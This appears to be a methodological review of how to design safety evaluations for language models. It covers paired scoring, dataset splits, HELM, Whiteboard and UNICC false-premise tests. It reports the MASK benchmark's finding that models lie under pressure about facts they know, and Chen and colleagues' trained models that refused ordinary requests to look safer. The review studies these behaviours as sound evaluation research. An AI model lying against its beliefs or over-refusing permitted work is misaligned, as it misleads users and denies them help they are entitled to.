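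The split prevents prompts used for fitting from also counting in the score, although near-duplicates can still end up on both sides. If a benchmark contains a question and a reworded copy, a random 60:40 split separates them 48% of the time. Splitting matters most for methods that can memorise prompts. There was little memorisation to prevent here, because an average over thousands of prompts hardly depends on any one of them.

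Features shared across a whole benchmark appear on both sides of the split. If its harmful prompts all use the same template, the fitted change may respond partly to the template, and it will then work just as well on the remaining 40%. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their results show generalisation only within the same benchmarks. They could test generalisation across benchmarks by fitting on 14 and scoring on the fifteenth, then repeating this for each benchmark in turn. The prompt-injection method closed 71% of the gap on one benchmark and almost none on two others, so this test could give very different results.

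One of Han and Takahashi's experiments shows that the source of the fitting prompts matters. In the main version, the harmless prompts came from the benchmarks for excessive refusal and general capability. For two models that had done badly, Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, an outside dataset. The effect on the excessive-refusal score went from −4.8 to +1.2 points for one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 for the other.

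Fitting and scoring on the same source made the method look worse here, although one would expect it to make the method look better. The method moves the model away from its typical activity on the harmless prompts. When those prompts came from the refusal benchmarks, it apparently made the model more likely to refuse similar ones. The two models were chosen for their poor results, so chance may account for some of the improvement, but using outside prompts clearly changed the results.

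Different axes can also share a source. CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests, supplies five of the 15 benchmarks and about a quarter of the prompts, across safety, cyber misuse and excessive refusal. Although no prompt counts on more than one axis, a quirk of that collection could affect three of the four scores.

Drawing every benchmark from a different source would not fix the other faults. Three AI models voted on each response, and they were unanimous on only 22% of the items. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same responses with a single judge, the safety gain sometimes became a loss. Their capability score for the small Llama models is also too low to be useful. It averaged 7.3 out of 100 before the intervention, while random guessing on MMLU, one of its two benchmarks, would contribute 12.5 points. A score that low has little room to fall, so seeing no change is weak evidence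 that the method did not harm capability.

### Counting the right answers that turn wrong

Both studies mostly report net changes, and a small net change can hide a lot of damage. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* proposes reporting which previously correct examples turn wrong. It suggests a paired comparison in which the model answers the same questions with and without the intervention. Write $n_{01}$ for the number of answers that go from wrong to right, $n_{10}$ for those that go from right to wrong, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{11}$ for those that stay wrong or stay right. Then

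$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}, \qquad \text{harm rate} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}$$

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right. One intervention fixes 60 wrong answers and breaks no right ones, and another fixes 160 and breaks 100. Both raise accuracy to 46%, but the second has a harm rate of 25% because it breaks a quarter of the answers that were originally right.

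The review doesn't include this test, but it cites an experiment with a similar lesson. Two programs revised the same drafts using the same retrieved evidence. On questions from one dataset, the first program raised the score for how well the text matched its sources by 12.9 points, and the second raised it by 8.0. But the first preserved the original meaning of only 16% of the drafts, compared with 90% for the second.

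Paired counts would also have made the IFEval check more sensitive. If 30 of the 200 answers change from right to wrong and 10 do the reverse, the score falls by 10 points and the method passes. But if the intervention had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 trials. To count these changes, the evaluator needs the model's answers to each question, and should count abstentions separately from errors. The questions must be the same before and after the intervention, but each axis can still have different ones.

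### What a change in the scores can mean

If only the optimised score rises, the method has probably learned something specific to those benchmarks, or the researcher has picked a lucky result. But a flat held-out score isn't conclusive, because the test set may be small. The agents' benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, with a minimum of 25, at which the standard error can reach 10 points. If the held-out score also rises, the method works on at least one other dataset, which is better evidence if that dataset comes from another source.

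When only the capability score changes, the change is usually a side effect of the intervention. Wrong answer keys and old leaks of test questions are less likely explanations, because they also affected the first measurement and largely cancel out in the comparison. New leaks don't cancel out, so if one capability benchmark suddenly improves and the others don't, the researcher should search the new training data for its questions.

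Results are harder to interpret when every score improves. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they asked agents to correct ten failures at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. Separate benchmarks for each failure would have taken too long, so they scored all ten from the same 548 Petri conversations. Of 340 trained models, 116 improved on all ten failures. The highest-scoring model reached 48 overall, compared with 22 for the best model the team accepted, and it was better on nine of the ten failures. The team rejected it because it refused too many requests that it should have answered. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

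Separate conversations for each failure wouldn't have prevented this, because a model that refuses more will look safer in almost any conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour. The team caught it by adding a score that gets worse when a model refuses without good reason. However, they rated refusals in the same adversarial conversations. A separate set of ordinary, harmless requests would better show how much the extra caution hurts users.

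## Evaluations that score the same questions on purpose

Separate datasets can't measure everything a safety suite is meant to score. Calibration, for example, depends on whether a model is more confident in the answers it gets right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, stating 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. Its average confidence is 60%, the same as its accuracy. If 45 of the right answers are among the confident ones, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 15 are, its accuracy is 30% on the answers given with 90% confidence and 90% on the rest, so its calibration error is 60 points. An evaluator who took accuracy from one set of questions and confidence from another would find 60% accuracy and 60% average confidence in both cases.

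*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports that on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, the small open model LLaDA had an average confidence of 95.1% when it was right and 95.0% when it was wrong. Its confidence was therefore useless for spotting errors, which the team could see only because they had recorded, for every question, both the model's confidence and whether its answer was right.

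### Telling ignorance from dishonesty

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth, or it may know the truth and say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by asking about the same fact in different ways. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The evaluation has three steps:

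1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other purpose, such as making a press statement more persuasive.
2. The evaluator asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, two more questions approach it indirectly.
3. Another AI model works out what each reply implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

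The model's consistent answer to the neutral questions counts as its belief. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A yes-or-no proposition has four possible outcomes:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | Yes | No |
| False | False | No | Yes |
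| False | True | No | No |

A test that compared only the statement with the truth would treat a lie and an honest mistake alike. If the evaluator measured beliefs on other propositions, the results would show how much the model knows in general, but not whether it knew this particular fact. (For one of MASK's six kinds of prompt the evaluator doesn't need to ask, because, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the prompt itself supplies the facts.)

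In MASK, a wrong answer key affects the accuracy score but not the honesty score, which doesn't use the key. A fault in a shared question therefore affects both scores only if both scoring rules use the faulty part. Both rules use the model's belief, so misreading that belief can distort both scores. In a manual check of 150 examples, human verdicts on lying matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

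Although accuracy and honesty were scored on the same propositions, accuracy tended to rise with training compute while honesty tended to fall. Across 27 models, compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The honesty score can make larger models look less honest than smaller ones when they aren't. It is one minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, and a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying. Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more opportunities to lie. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 50% of the propositions and lies about half of those, while a large one has beliefs on 90% and lies about 40% of those. The small model lies on 25% of all examples and the large one on 36%,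 so the large model gets the worse score even though it lies about a smaller share of its beliefs. Dividing the number of lies by the number of propositions on which the model has a belief would fix this, which is possible only because beliefs and lies are measured on the same propositions.

### False premises in a UN system

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) faced a similar problem when it tested a system that answers questions about World Bank documents. The system retrieves passages from the documents and gives them to Apertus, an open Swiss language model, which writes the answer. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the system corrects users who start from a false premise.

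Each of the 110 questions has several versions. One question is about the kind of sectors that new jobs in Bangladesh moved to after 2016. The true version states that the jobs moved to less productive sectors, which matches the source document, and the false version states that they moved to more productive ones. The same question follows both statements.

Apertus accepted the false premise in 102 of the 110 questions, or 92.7%. The team then looked only at the 15 questions for which Apertus had answered the true version correctly. It accepted the false premise in 8 of these, or 53.3%. Subtraction gives the results for the other 95 questions:

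| Apertus on the true version | Accepted the false premise | Corrected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Not correct | 94 | 1 | 95 |
| Total | 102 | 8 | 110 |

The 53.3% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 30% to 75%. But Apertus corrected almost half of the false premises when it had answered the true version correctly, and only one in 95 when it had not. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

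Separate question sets would have given only the totals. Write $K$ for the event that the system knows the answer and $A$ for the event that it accepts the false premise. The two totals limit the acceptance rate on known questions only to a range:

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\;P(K)+P(A)-1\big)}{P(K)} \;\le\; P(A \mid K) \;\le\; \min\left(1,\;\frac{P(A)}{P(K)}\right)$$

With $P(K)$ at 15/110 and $P(A)$ at 102/110, the rate could be anywhere from 47% to 100%. Apertus might have corrected about half of the false premises it could recognise, or none of them. Adding more questions to each set would make the totals more precise but wouldn't narrow this range much.

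The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Only 8 of the 102 false premises that Apertus accepted were on questions it had answered correctly, so better retrieval might help more than training it to contradict users. The team also tested GPT-5 without any documents. It accepted 89 of the 110 false premises, not far below Apertus's rate, but 55 of those 89 were on questions it had answered correctly, so training it to contradict users seems likely to help more than giving it information.

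The weakness of this analysis is its test of knowledge. The true version of each question states the true claim before asking about it, so a model may repeat what it has just read. Even with this help, Apertus answered only 15 correctly. GPT-5 answered 74 correctly without documents but only 24 with the same retrieval system as Apertus, perhaps because retrieval often missed the relevant passage and the model relied on the passages it was given. Apertus may therefore have answered its 15 correctly because retrieval worked, not because it knew the answers. Neutral questions with no premise, like those in MASK, would test knowledge better.

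The acceptance rate may also be too high, because Dandapani and colleagues define it as one minus the rate of correction. A reply that the documents don't mention the topic probably counts as accepting the premise.

### HELM and many scores for each task

The best-known case for sharing questions is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022), which introduced HELM, a large suite from Stanford University. Most earlier benchmarks measured accuracy, and other properties were tested on separate datasets, if at all. HELM used 16 core tasks, such as question answering and summarisation, and seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, calibration, bias and toxicity. It covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of task and measure.

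Liang and colleagues wanted to measure each property in the settings where people would use the model. A toxicity score from prompts designed to provoke toxic text is a poor measure of how often a model's summaries are toxic. They also wanted to show trade-offs between properties and to stop developers from treating everything except accuracy as secondary.

Their calibration results support the point about trade-offs. Higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, but with better calibration on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A suite that took accuracy from one of these datasets and calibration from the other would show neither pattern.

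But HELM also had 26 tasks beyond its core tasks, which tested specific skills and risks. Models rarely produced toxic text on the core tasks but did so much more often when given toxic prompts from a special dataset, so measuring toxicity only on the core tasks would have missed this.

HELM also has scores that are linked by construction. Its robustness and fairness scores are the model's worst-case accuracy when the evaluator alters the questions, for example by adding typos or changing the dialect. Both correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy, as expected, since they are themselves forms of accuracy. In one exception, a model's accuracy on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after such alterations. The questions were otherwise the same, so the alterations must have caused the drop.

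### Limiting the link between two scores

An evaluator who needs shared prompts can still try to keep the scoring rules from creating a correlation between the scores. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether imaginative models hallucinate more. Its benchmark, Whiteboard, gave 79 models the same 80 prompts, such as writing a story from a fixed list of facts. A program scored each reply for imagination (new content that the prompt allows) and hallucination (content that the prompt doesn't support).

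The program computes both scores from smaller measurements, such as the share of claims that have support. If one measurement counted toward both scores, it would make them correlate regardless of what the model did. Tang and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. In one version of the scores, they subtracted part of the hallucination score $H$ from the imagination score $I$, and vice versa. They also used regression to remove from both scores whatever the shared measurements could predict, then correlated what was left.

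They divided imagination into seven kinds and hallucination into ten. They left one kind of hallucination, contradictions between tasks, out of the comparison and correlated the other nine with each kind of imagination in three versions of the scores, giving 189 correlations. Only 23 passed all their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative, meaning that more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less.

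The regression changed almost nothing because the reported pairs of scores shared no measurements. The team had already separated the measurements in the scoring rules, which is much like using a separate dataset for each axis.

The subtraction is riskier because it can create a correlation. If $I$ and $H$ are unrelated and equally spread out, subtracting a fraction $\beta$ of each from the other gives

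$$\text{Corr}(I-\beta H,\; H-\beta I) = \frac{-2\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2, this is −0.38. So if there was no link to begin with, an adjustment meant to remove a positive link produces a negative one. The main finding doesn't depend on the subtraction, since 15 of the 22 negative correlations came from versions of the scores without it. But when people rated the same replies, their overall ratings of imagination and hallucination correlated at only −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the program's scores. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of that difference, but the scoring rules probably account for part of the negative link.

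Scoring one reply twice also exposes both scores to the same chance variation. A garbled reply, for example, is likely to be both unimaginative and unsupported. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring different replies to the same prompt, as Darshan and colleagues did.

The team was studying a common way of detecting hallucinations, which is to ask a question several times and distrust answers that vary. This method should fail when a model repeats the same error. When asked what sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times. The team called an error a "Ghost" if more than half of the replies gave the same wrong answer, and "Flickering" otherwise.

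The team measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5. With three replies per question, AUC was 0.35 to 0.46 higher for Flickering errors than for Ghosts. But this result is nearly circular, as they acknowledge, because they used agreement among the replies both to sort the errors and to detect them.

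In a stricter test, they collected 18 replies per question from LLaDA. They used nine to decide whether the model had hallucinated and which type of error it was, and the other nine to measure how much the replies varied. They repeated this with 50 random splits. When they measured variation in wording, the average gap in AUC was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA, and it was positive in every split. On PopQA, it was only 0.07. When they measured variation in meaning, the PopQA gap fell to 0.02 and was positive in just 76% of the splits. The effect held on two of the three datasets. The test used only 50 questions per dataset and one model, and the splits reuse the same replies, so they are not independent.

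As in SimpleQA's calibration tests, separate replies don't protect against a wrong answer key. With a wrong key, a question that the model always answers correctly would look like a Ghost. Darshan and colleagues rechecked more than 1,200 Ghosts with automated tools and reclassified only six as correct answers. But the recheck apparently used the same answer keys, so it could catch correct answers worded differently from the key, but not errors in the key itself.

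### Comparing two models on the same questions

Giving two models, or two versions of one model, the same questions also helps an evaluator compare them. Some questions are much harder than others, so if each model gets a different set, one may do better just because its questions were easier.

Suppose both models answer $n$ questions, their scores on single questions have variance $\sigma^2$, and the two models' scores on the same question have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the difference between their averages is then

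$$\text{Var}(\bar X - \bar Y) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With different questions, $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ is 0.5 on shared questions, the evaluator needs only half as many questions for the same precision.

Whiteboard shows how large the benefit can be. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in the imagination scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%. Tang and colleagues compared 58 models in all 1,653 possible pairs. A paired test, which compares the two models' scores prompt by prompt, found a reliable difference in only 54 pairs (about 3%), while an unpaired test of the same scores found none. The reported variances imply that pairing roughly halves the standard error, about as much as using four times as many prompts would.

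The benefit of pairing was smaller in the UNICC evaluation. With the same retrieval system, GPT-5 corrected 20 of the 110 false premises and Apertus corrected 8. An unpaired test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.015, and the team's paired test gives 0.004 before adjustment for multiple tests. The paired result implies that GPT-5 corrected 14 premises that Apertus accepted, and Apertus corrected 2 that GPT-5 accepted.

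None of this conflicts with separate datasets for separate axes, since the questions have to stay the same only within each axis:

| | Capability | Hallucination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
| After the intervention | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |

This design keeps the leak protection of separate datasets and gives every axis the precision of a paired comparison. An honesty test can include its own neutral questions to measure the model's knowledge.

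### The cost of separate datasets

Each added dataset means more questions to write and new queries for every model. HELM needed 17.4 million queries, which cost about $38,000 for commercial models and took 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. Once an evaluator has saved the replies, computing another score from them often costs almost nothing.

Good questions can be harder to obtain than computing time. The UNICC team started with 1,278 paragraphs and ended with 110 usable items. The MASK team had people write the pressure prompts because automatically generated ones were poor and too similar. A small team may therefore have to choose between one good dataset and three mediocre ones.

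Sharing questions can also require many extra items if the evaluator is interested in only some of them. Apertus answered the true version correctly for 15 of the 110 items. At that rate, a team that wanted 100 such items would need about 730 in total, and would have to start with roughly 8,500 paragraphs.

Separate datasets also differ in difficulty, which can make their scores hard to interpret together. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence and is right on 85% of the questions in an easy capability set and 40% of those in a hard calibration set. The reported scores would be 85% accuracy and a calibration error of 40 points. Both are correct, but a reader who combined them would wrongly conclude that the model is badly overconfident on the easy questions, where its calibration error is only 5 points.

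An evaluator can match the difficulty of the question sets by dividing one large collection at random, but a leak of the whole collection would then affect every score. Using different sources avoids that problem but makes difficulty harder to match. Different sources still seem the better choice for a suite meant to detect leaks, because the evaluator can show how hard the calibration questions were by reporting accuracy on them beside the calibration error. This works as long as the suite doesn't count that accuracy as a second capability result.
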